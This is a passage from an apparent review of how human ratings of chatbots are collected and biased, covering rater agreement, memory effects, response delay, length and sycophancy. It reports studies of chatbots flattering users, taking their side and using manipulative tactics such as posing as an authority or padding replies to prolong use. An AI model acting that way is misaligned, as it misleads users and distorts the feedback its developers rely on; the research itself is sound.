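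A "cannot tell" option lets raters say when they have no basis for judgement. Otherwise they have to guess or leave the question blank, and the developer can't separate the guesses from informed answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge confidently. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

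So the physicians abstained more where the option was most needed, even though they could see a reference answer. But their rates varied enormously, and some abstained on more than 40% of the hardest questions. If cautious and confident physicians also judge answers differently, removing the abstentions biases the remaining judgements, much as nonresponse does. All ten physicians had the option, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy it added. Most of the language models used as graders rarely abstained. Seven of the nine did so on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the strongest never did.

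Developers can also ask raters how confident they are, though the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human raters and a language model judged the same items and reported their confidence on a five-point scale. When both gave a 5, they agreed 97% of the time, but when the model gave a 4, its agreement with confident people was no better than chance. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that high human confidence didn't improve agreement with an automatic judge, with a kappa of 0.11 on the 31 items with the highest confidence. Both results measure agreement with a language model, so they don't directly show whether confident people were more often right.

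### Free text and chatbot interviewers

In free text, the rater can name the problem, such as that the answer was too long or the laptop had no touchscreen. A person or a program must sort the comments into categories before they can be counted, and this sorting adds its own errors. Many comments are also too short to sort, such as "Bad answer", which could refer to almost anything.

If a user said only that a response was bad, a human interviewer would ask what was bad about it, and chatbots can now do the same. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, tested this with a web survey of 1,800 people in the US. The questions were about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and jobs, so the results apply only indirectly to ratings of AI. One group got no follow-up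 questions. For a second group, the chatbot categorised each answer and asked whether it had understood correctly. For a third, it asked people to say more or to rephrase an unclear answer.

Requests for more detail made answers to the opinion questions considerably more specific and better explained. They didn't make them more relevant or complete, partly because nearly all the answers were already relevant. The interview took about six minutes on average instead of three. The first follow-up raised dropout by two to three percentage points, and those who stayed rated the survey slightly less easy and satisfying and more frustrating. These differences were under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the people who disliked the survey most may have left before rating it.

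The confirmation questions had a different problem. Respondents accepted the chatbot's proposed category 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question, but independent coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot's categories only 61% to 91% of the time. The coders may have been wrong in some cases, since the respondents knew what they had meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. The researchers attribute the gap to *acquiescence*, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. If a chatbot ended a session with "It sounds like this solved your problem. Is that right?", a yes would be weak evidence that the problem was solved. Barari and colleagues suggest showing the proposed category in a list of alternatives instead.

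*Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* (Barari, Slowinski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NORC experiment with 1,200 people, which also found more specific answers along with higher dropout and lower ratings of the survey. People on phones had the worse experience without giving better answers. The researchers recommend saving follow-ups for the middle or end of a survey, but this advice is hard to apply to a feedback form with one question. Both experiments used 2024 software, and newer chatbots may ask better questions.

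### How far evaluators agree

Evaluators agree most when they have a narrow question and a clear rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a response committed one particular violation from a written list, and they agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The physicians in the German study had a reference answer for judging whether answers were correct, and they reached an average kappa of 0.61. They had no such standard when they rated how difficult the questions were, and their agreement was only 0.21 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

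Professional annotators can also struggle with vague categories. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from research abstracts, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.17). The paper recommends using fewer labels and checkable criteria, and testing human agreement before using the labels to score an automatic judge.

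Agreement between raters on mental health responses varies widely across studies. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had 90 minutes of joint training and detailed descriptions of every score. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. People often treat anything below 0.40 as poor. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged how chatbots handled suicide risk by choosing between categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", and agreement was about 0.77. The two studies used different responses and measures, so the rating form may not explain the whole gap. An intraclass correlation also falls when the responses are all of similar quality, even if raters differ only slightly.

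### Noise or a difference in values

The usual remedy for disagreement among raters is to average their scores or take a majority vote. This makes sense if they are judging the same thing and their errors are random. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) draws on work by researchers who dispute this assumption and argue that disagreement often reflects different interpretations, which majority votes erase.

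Jafari and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence for this view. Psychiatrists used one of their scales to rate whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4, which is too regular to be random error. In interviews afterwards, C described giving high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view.

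If the instructions had said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, A and C might have given nearly identical scores. But someone would have had to choose that rule, and A and C would presumably still disagree about whether it was right. High agreement under a strict rubric shows that people can apply it, but they may not endorse it. With only three psychiatrists, the study also can't show how common each view is in the profession.

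Raters can disagree for reasons other than their values. Some raters are harsher overall, and subtracting each rater's average score corrects for much of that. Some items are hard to judge, and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* interprets disagreement among its five raters this way. Researchers can help separate these causes by showing people the same response again a few weeks later, since people who are guessing tend to change their answers more often than people with a firm standard.

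The distinction affects what a larger panel can achieve. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts scored transcripts of simulated AI counselling. On most scales a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26, but the estimated reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 to 0.84, a range that is approximate because not every expert scored every transcript. If the experts differed through random error, the average is closer to the truth than any one expert's score. If they differed in values, it mainly reflects who was on the panel. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole sample by an average of 2.8 places. Recruiting thousands more people of the same ages would make the ranking more precise, but it wouldn't settle whose preferences the developer should follow.

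## When the question is put: memory and interruption

Even a rater whose values stay the same can judge the same conversation differently at different times. If a chatbot misunderstands the laptop buyer twice and then finds a good laptop, the buyer may be annoyed halfway through, pleased at the end, and unable to recall the misunderstandings a week later.

*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice assistants, gives the usual argument for asking early. Users who answer afterwards have to reconstruct the experience from memory, and they easily forget brief moments of frustration or relief. Asking at the end of a session shortens the delay, but people can sum up an experience badly even when they remember the facts.

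### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. Most found the warmer water less painful but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied, and the students rated their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14.

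The researchers then asked which trial the students would rather repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Seventeen of those 22 were among the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds. The other 11 students split almost evenly.

This fits the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. The extra influence of the last part is called *recency*. The students also showed *duration neglect*, meaning the length of the experience had little effect on their judgement. Most knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

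Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found the same pattern in hospital. They recorded pain during 154 colonoscopies and 133 lithotripsies, which break up stones in the body, and later asked the patients to judge the total pain. These judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant.

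*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested whether changing the ending would change the memory, in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 out of 10 instead of 2.5), but afterwards rated the total discomfort only half a point lower (4.4 instead of 4.9).

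In the same trial, average pain predicted remembered discomfort better (a correlation of 0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many kinds of experience and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations. The overall average predicted those evaluations about as well, and duration had essentially no effect.

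A high correlation doesn't prove that people rely on the peak and the end, because an experience with a good peak and a good end usually has a good average too. A stricter test is whether adding the peak and end improves a prediction that already uses the average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, ran this test on 1,889 people who reported their happiness several times a day for four weeks. The average explained 45.7% of the variation in how far people agreed with "In general, I feel happy". Adding each person's happiest and last moments raised this to 48.1%. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average response over the four weeks, the same addition raised the variation explained only from 54.9% to 55.1%.

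Chatbot sessions are much shorter than four weeks and much milder than a colonoscopy, so the findings from those studies don't transfer directly. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) is closer, because its participants did a mentally demanding task. Their memories of effort and discomfort depended on the average, peak and final levels during the task, but not on the total. The peak-end rule may be even weaker when little is at stake. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews earlier work, including research on ordinary days in which the average best predicted people's overall ratings and the end hardly mattered.

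### A ten-turn example

Suppose the laptop buyer has a ten-turn chat and rates each turn from 0 to 10 as it happens.

| Turn | What the chatbot does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the laptop is for | 7 |
| 2 | Explains screen types | 7 |
| 3 | Suggests three models | 8 |
| 4 | Compares their prices | 7 |
| 5 | Forgets the budget and recommends a far dearer model | 1 |
| 6 | Apologises, but is still over budget | 3 |
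| 7 | Finds a suitable model | 6 |
| 8 | Checks its battery life | 7 |
| 9 | Explains the warranty | 8 |
| 10 | Summarises the choice | 8 |

The ratings average 6.2. A simple version of the peak-end rule averages the most extreme rating, the 1 at turn 5, with the final 8, and predicts an overall rating of 4.5. A buyer who judged only by the last turn would give an 8. The developer could therefore record a poor, fair or very good session, depending on how the buyer sums up the chat.

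The order of the turns affects two of these figures. If the budget mistake came last and everything else stayed the same, the average would still be 6.2, but the peak-end prediction and the last-turn rating would both fall to 1.

The example also reproduces the cold-water result. If the buyer gave up after turn 5, the average would be 6.0 and the peak-end prediction would be 1. Staying for the poor apology at turn 6 lowers the average to 5.5 but raises the peak-end prediction to 2. A developer relying on end-of-session ratings might conclude that the apology helped, when it only made a bad ending milder.

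In a chat with both good and bad moments, it isn't obvious which moment counts as the peak. The pain studies used the worst moment, while Scharbert and colleagues used the happiest. Taking the buyer's best turn as the peak would give (8 + 8)/2 = 8. Researchers testing the rule on chatbots therefore need to define the peak before they see the final ratings.

### Turn-by-turn ratings and one rating at the end

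Smith and colleagues suggest recency as a possible reason why later turns counted for more in their final scores. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) also found that a successful suggestion counted for more in the final turn than earlier. Memory may not be the cause in either case. Smith and colleagues' chats opened with greetings, which gave people little to judge. In a conversation with a practical goal, the last turn often decides whether the user gets what they came for, so it may deserve more weight.

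*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* found that early turns counted for more, but the exact weights made little difference. The researchers took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to tell which was which from the user's ratings of individual turns. They were right 86.6% of the time using a plain average of the ratings, and only slightly more often, 87.8%, when they weighted the turns by position. The conversations had only about three replies each, which left little room for the average and the ending to differ. Users also rated the turns after the conversation, when they already knew how it had ended.

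Turn-by-turn ratings can also reveal trends that an overall average hides. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated successive replies written by a language model or by humans. The two had similar average scores for overall quality, but the model's ratings fell relative to the human ones as the dialogue went on.

Wang and colleagues used data in which users also gave reasons for their low scores, so each complaint was tied to a particular reply. But each person had to give about 72 scores. Asking a single question at the end is much less work but gives a noisier result. When Smith and colleagues compared batches of their data, end-of-conversation scores varied more than turn-by-turn scores, perhaps because each conversation supplied only one final score but typically six turn ratings. A suitably weighted average of the two kinds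 of rating detected differences between chatbots slightly faster than the final scores alone.

Ratings given at the end of a conversation may also be higher than the average of those given during it. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people rated their enjoyment at 3.92 on average while talking to a robot and 4.50 afterwards. A language model's ratings of the same conversations also rose, from 4.29 to 4.50. Four people are far too few to establish a pattern, but the rise in the model's ratings is a reason not to assume that human forgetting caused the difference.

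*The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, a larger study of everyday feelings, separates the effects of forgetting and summarising. Its 399 participants rated their feelings over periods of different lengths. They rated both positive and negative feelings higher for a whole week than the average of their daily ratings. But when they looked back at the end of the week and rated each day separately, this inflation did not appear. Being asked to summarise a longer period seems to have raised the ratings. If the same is true when people rate chatbots, asking about a long session sooner won't remove the inflation, though asking about separate parts of it might.

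### Experience sampling

*Experience sampling* means asking people brief questions at chosen moments in daily life instead of once at the end. The method comes from psychology, and Scharbert and colleagues credit it to a 1987 paper by Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson. Researchers can send the questions at random times, at fixed times or after particular events.

Random prompts give a fair picture of someone's day because people can't prepare for them. They are inefficient for studying chatbots, which most people use for only a small part of the day. Suppose a person chats for 20 minutes a day and receives four random prompts between 9 am and 6 pm. Over four weeks, only about 4 of the 112 prompts would arrive during a chat. For the rest, the person would have to recall an earlier conversation, which brings back the memory problem.

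Fixed times, such as noon and 6 pm, are easier for participants to plan around, but they always sample the same parts of the day, and people may start to anticipate the question.

Event-triggered prompts appear after a relevant event, such as the end of a chat or a request for a new answer. They suit AI systems because the software can detect these events automatically. The choice of event determines which interactions get rated. A prompt that appears only after a request for a new answer will mostly collect opinions of answers that users disliked, and one that appears when a task is complete will miss everyone who gave up. Claude Code's survey combines a trigger with random sampling, appearing in a random share of eligible sessions.

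Frequent questions are tiring, and people skip many of them. Scharbert and colleagues sent four or five prompts a day for four weeks. On average, participants gave usable responses to about 44% of the scheduled prompts in the worst of the four samples and 67% in the best. Those figures exclude people with fewer than ten usable responses, so the rate among all participants was lower. The researchers also discarded 2,192 responses in which someone had given the same answer to every question, a common sign of inattention. The incentives to persist included cash, course credit and a €10,000 raffle, which developers are unlikely to offer ordinary users.

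Missed survey prompts can also cause nonresponse bias. A user struggling to fix broken code has less time to answer than one whose code works, so the worst moments may go unrated.

### How asking changes the interaction

*Measurement reactivity* is a change in what people do or think because someone is measuring it. A chatbot user who expects to rate every reply may read more carefully, notice more mistakes or end the conversation sooner. Ma and colleagues warn that surveys interrupt an interaction and remind people that they are in a test.

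The pain and film experiments found little sign that rating an experience as it happens changes how people judge it afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water study without the discomfort meter, and 24 of 37 people still chose the longer trial (65%, compared with 69% in the original study). *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (2014) reports that people gave film clips much the same overall ratings whether or not they had rated each moment.

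Unlike cold water and films, chatbots respond to the person rating them, and in one of the tests by Smith and colleagues the ratings directly changed the conversation. After every message, people stopped to choose between replies from two chatbots and write a reason for their choice. The chosen reply became part of the conversation and both chatbots had to continue from it, so neither would have produced the same conversation alone.

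A developer can measure reactivity by randomly assigning some users to rate every turn and others to rate the conversation only at the end. Any systematic difference in final ratings, session length or completed tasks would be due to the extra questions. Comparing users who volunteer to rate every turn with everyone else wouldn't work, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Researchers have also tried to measure satisfaction without asking questions during the interaction. Ma and colleagues recorded 49 people talking to voice assistants and found that features of their speech correlated with satisfaction. A program trained on these features sorted experiences into good, neutral and bad better than chance. However, the assistants were unusually easy to tell apart, since the worst was irritable, took nine seconds to reply and had a noisy voice. The researchers also judged the program's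 accuracy against questionnaires completed after each session, so its success doesn't show that speech captures what those questionnaires miss.

### Memory fades while knowledge grows

Delay makes memory worse, but it also gives people time to learn what the AI's answer led to, so the best time to ask depends on the question. The laptop buyer can best judge the chatbot's clarity right after the chat, but can't judge whether its advice was good until the laptop arrives.

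A simple model treats the expected error after a delay of *t* days as the sum of two parts,

*E*(*t*) = *M*(*t*) + *K*(*t*),

where *M* is the error from fading memory and *K* is the error from not knowing the consequences. Suppose that *M* grows by 0.02 a day, while *K* is 0.50 until the laptop arrives on day 7 and 0.05 after that. Asking about the quality of the advice immediately gives an error of 0.50. Waiting until day 8 reduces it to 0.21, but by day 30 it has risen to 0.65, worse than asking at once. For a question about clarity, *K* is zero throughout, so the developer should ask immediately.

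The two parts can interact, because learning the result may change how people remember the experience. Kahneman and colleagues mention evidence that people may disregard the pleasure of hoping for a good outcome if the episode ends in disappointment. A buyer who enjoyed the chat might remember it as a waste of time once the wrong laptop arrives. To learn about both the chat and the purchase, the developer needs the buyer to rate the chat before knowing the result.

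According to the review in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the influence of the peak and end of an experience fades somewhere between three and seven weeks afterward. People then rely more on general knowledge about that kind of event. A user asked about a chat from two months ago may mostly report what they think of chatbots in general.

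A distorted memory can still be worth measuring if the developer wants to predict what people will do next. In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, pain recorded during the procedure did not significantly predict whether patients came back for another one, but remembered pain did. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. End-of-session ratings might likewise be better than turn-by-turn ratings at predicting whether users return to a chatbot. But returning for a colonoscopy is usually good for the patient, whereas a user may keep returning to a chatbot that gives bad advice pleasantly.

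## What sways a rating besides the behaviour judged

Suppose two people get identical laptop recommendations from a chatbot, one after two seconds and the other after nine. If the person who waited longer calls the answer more thoughtful, the difference is due to a response bias. When two versions of a chatbot differ in speed, length or flattery, this kind of bias can determine which one looks better.

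### Response delay

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 240 people in the US. Each participant did three tasks with GPT-4o, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The researchers randomly assigned participants to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. The text arrived at the same speed for everyone, and participants saw no "thinking" label during the wait. At the end, they rated the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities.

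The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity, relevance and trust, or on what people did. They sent similar numbers of prompts and copied, pasted and started new chats at similar rates, so nobody could have told from the logs alone that opinions differed.

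The gap in thoughtfulness is small, about 0.3 standard deviations. The result for usefulness is less secure than the one for thoughtfulness (p = 0.028 against p = 0.007). Even if delay had no effect, seven independent tests would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one p-value as low as 0.028. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than planned. Half a second of extra lag was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group but not from the 20-second group, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

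Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference. Tan and colleagues connect the first reaction to the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. People can draw the opposite conclusion where they expect speed. They also cite research in which web searchers preferred the faster-loading page even when the content was identical.

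A wait is sometimes evidence of effort, since some models spend longer reasoning through a problem. It is misleading if the developer added the pause for effect or if one model ran on slower hardware. A developer comparing two models can remove this influence by giving both the same delay, but the ratings will then leave out any benefit users would get from the faster model's speed.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

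Length can affect ratings much more than delay. In Smith and colleagues' side-by-side test, longer replies won 77% of the time, which would equal a lead of about 210 points on a leaderboard. Longer replies may have deserved some of that lead, because the chatbots were early ones and a very short reply can end a conversation.

Public leaderboards such as Arena try to separate style from the rest of an answer by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. For length, the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B becomes

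P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + β*x*)),

where *x* is the difference in length between the two answers and β is how strongly length sways votes. A common choice for *x* is the difference divided by the total, (*L*_A − *L*_B) / (*L*_A + *L*_B). Headings, lists and bold text get their own terms in the same way. The two chatbots meet many times, and sometimes A gives the longer answer and sometimes B does. If the longer answer tends to win whichever chatbot wrote it, the fitted β is positive.

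Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, which gives it a 100-point lead, but always writes 300 words to B's 100. Then *x* is 0.5. If β, estimated from all the leaderboard's votes, is 0.6, length accounts for 0.30 of A's advantage of 0.575 in the exponent. The remaining 0.275 corresponds to a win rate of 57% and a lead of 48 points, so the adjustment removes about half the lead.

The adjustment underrates A if its answers are longer because they contain more of what users need. Longer answers win more votes, but people might be choosing them for their completeness or merely because they look thorough. To find out, researchers would have to pad some answers without adding information and see whether they still gained votes. The adjustment also covers only features that somebody has measured. A program can count headings, but judging whether an answer sounds confident requires another model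 or a human.

Confidence matters most to raters who can't check an answer. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about chatbot replies that used manipulative tactics. When a chatbot flattered a user with a very high estimate of their IQ, one participant who knew little about AI said they would immediately assume it was right. But 29 of the 34 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor, so a blatant claim to authority can backfire. The interviews didn't measure how much a confident tone raises a rating. An experiment could do so by asking people to rate the same answer with and without phrases such as "I'm not certain".

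A confident tone is useful information if the chatbot is right more often when it sounds sure. Developers can check this by comparing the accuracy of its confident and hesitant answers. If both are equally accurate, raters who reward confidence are rewarding a tone that is unrelated to accuracy.

### Agreement and flattery

People also give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had voted that the person in their position was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or sided with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot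 set up to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

The table shows how much the supportive replies, compared with the critical ones, moved people's answers on seven-point scales. "Repair" means willingness to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
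| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was about 13% higher, but their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A developer who saw only the quality ratings would have chosen the supportive chatbot. This helps explain why the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for sycophancy had done well in user tests.

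Warm, human-like wording had no significant effect on quality ratings in the first experiment, so support seems to have mattered more than tone. Participants who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought an AI had written the same reply. The AI label made participants more sceptical of the adviser, but it didn't significantly weaken the effect of flattery on their judgements of themselves. They still agreed with the adviser when it supported their side of the argument.

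The experiments had no neutral reply, partly because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as liking for support. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants who felt they were right may have been. The researchers also asked people after a single conversation what they intended to do, but did not check whether they later apologised.

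How often this bias affects real ratings depends on how often chatbots flatter. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but those models are no longer current. Anthropic later reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's figures came from an automatic classifier and a different definition of sycophancy, so they don't show how much chatbots have improved.

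### Politeness to the computer that asks

People often soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for it. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) tested whether they do the same for machines. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer, then rated that computer by answering questions on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher and more uniform ratings than either other group. A second study of 30 people found the same for computers that spoke.

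Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment as closely as possible. CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the theory that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated it on 21 adjectives, either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In a version published in 1994, with ten people in each group, the average ratings were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. With 132 people, Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

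The new result makes an effect as large as the original very unlikely for desktop computers, but its margin of error still allows a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the delay effect on thoughtfulness. Heyselaar suggests that the original participants were responding to a novelty, because few people in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially. Alternatively, today's participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected and so been polite to both.

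*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots could bring the effect back because they converse far more naturally than a 1990s tutoring program, and predicts that social responses will persist while chatbots are still new. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments used simple computers in single sessions, but a current chatbot may remember a user for months. However, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people rated a chatbot as less benevolent than a human who gave feedback.

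None of these studies tests whether people rate a current chatbot more kindly when the chatbot itself asks for the rating. A developer could find out by having the chatbot ask "How did I do?" in a random half of sessions and showing the same question on a plain form from the company in the other half. The form would need to appear at the same moment as the chatbot's question, because if it came later, memory would also affect the ratings.

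### Acquiescence, halo effects and careless answers

Some distortions come from how people fill in forms, whatever the chatbot did. One is acquiescence, the habit of saying yes. In the study by Barari and colleagues, it made people too ready to accept the chatbot interviewer's summaries. Rating forms often encourage it. All seven of Tan and colleagues' questions asked people how far they agreed with a favourable statement, such as that the answers were clear. Acquiescence may have helped raise the averages to around 6, though it can't easily explain the differences between randomly assigned groups.

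The standard remedy is to word half the statements negatively. Suppose a rater's true opinion of an answer's clarity is *t* on a seven-point scale, and acquiescence adds *a* to any agreement score. The rater gives "The answer was clear" a score of *t* + *a*, and "The answer was confusing" a score of (8 − *t*) + *a*. Subtracting the second score from 8 puts it on the same scale as the first and gives *t* − *a*. The average of the two is

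[(*t* + *a*) + (*t* − *a*)] / 2 = *t*,

so the acquiescence cancels. If *t* is 5 and *a* is 0.5, the two scores are 5.5 and 4.5, and their average is the correct 5. This works only if people read carefully enough to notice that the wording has changed direction.

A *halo effect* is when one overall impression colours the ratings of separate qualities. It may explain why the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave such similar scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm. Cheng and colleagues' results also look like a halo effect. The supportive chatbot scored 6% to 8% higher on trust in its capability, although taking someone's side in an argument does little to show skill. Delay had a narrower effect, raising ratings of thoughtfulness without significantly changing those of clarity or trust. This suggests that people drew a specific conclusion from the wait instead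 of just liking the chatbot more.

Researchers can test for a halo effect by changing one quality of an answer and seeing whether ratings of its other qualities change. If rewriting an answer in a friendlier tone, without changing any facts, raises its accuracy ratings, then those ratings partly measure friendliness. Correlated scores are weaker evidence of a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways.

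Tired or hurried evaluators may stop judging the answers altogether. If they click at random, chatbots look more alike, but if they share a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, the ratings favour whichever chatbot's answers fit it. Suppose careful evaluators prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 64% of the time, but a fifth of the evaluators click at random. A still leads, but its win rate falls to 61% and its rating lead from 100 points to 79. If that fifth instead always pick the longer answer, and A's answers are longer, its win rate rises to 71% and its lead to 157 points. If B's answers are longer, A's lead almost disappears.

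Researchers commonly look for careless participants with trick questions and minimum completion times. Tan and colleagues removed three of 309 participants, one for failing an attention check and two for going too fast. Such checks may miss an evaluator who reads closely for the first half-hour and skims for the second. Repeating some early pairs near the end, with left and right swapped, would show whether the evaluator's choices had become less consistent. Randomizing the order of pairs for each person also keeps fatigue from always affecting the same chatbot.

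### Tactics that users fail to notice

Raters can only discount an influence they have noticed. Shi and colleagues wrote 11 scenarios, based largely on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request. They showed the replies in random order and asked 34 participants whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive, without telling them that one reply was designed to be manipulative.

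| Tactic | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Promoting particular brands | 31 |
| Posing as an authority | 29 |
| Padding the reply to prolong the interaction | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding where the information came from | 15 |

People tended to spot replies that broke an obvious rule, such as a sexual message to a 14-year-old. They were more likely to miss tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some mistook padding for thoroughness and flattery for politeness, while others focused on whether the reply had solved the problem. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were not clearly better at noticing.

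The paper reports that, overall, people recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The higher rate may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer had explained it. Both rates probably overstate how often people would recognise the tactic in everyday use, where nobody shows them a neutral reply for comparison or asks about manipulation. All the participants were under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the rates may not hold for other groups.

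People preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) where they recognised the tactic. The figure was 8 out of 25 for flattery and 1 out of 31 for brand promotion. One participant doubted the flattering IQ estimate but still liked getting a definite number.

### When an influence is not an error

That participant's choice suggests that some of these influences may not be bias. People use chatbots partly for their speed and warmth, and a reply that makes someone feel better may have given them what they wanted. If a developer corrected every rating for tone, users who value a kind tone couldn't express that in their ratings. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy because they aren't sure the case against sycophancy is complete.

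The disagreement is harder to settle because the word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that researchers apply it to agreeing with false claims, to excessive praise and to withholding criticism. A single adjustment for sycophancy would treat praise for a first attempt at a poem, which someone could reasonably want, the same as confirming a false belief about medication, which hardly anyone wants from a chatbot.

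One way to tell an error from a preference is to ask whether the rater would stand by the rating after learning what influenced it. If the person who waited nine seconds for laptop advice learned that the developer had added the pause, they would probably no longer think the pause made the answer more thoughtful. Someone who rated a chatbot highly for being quick would have no reason to change their mind. Whether an influence is an error also depends on what the rater was asked, since a reply's friendliness is relevant to how pleasant it is but not to how accurate it is.

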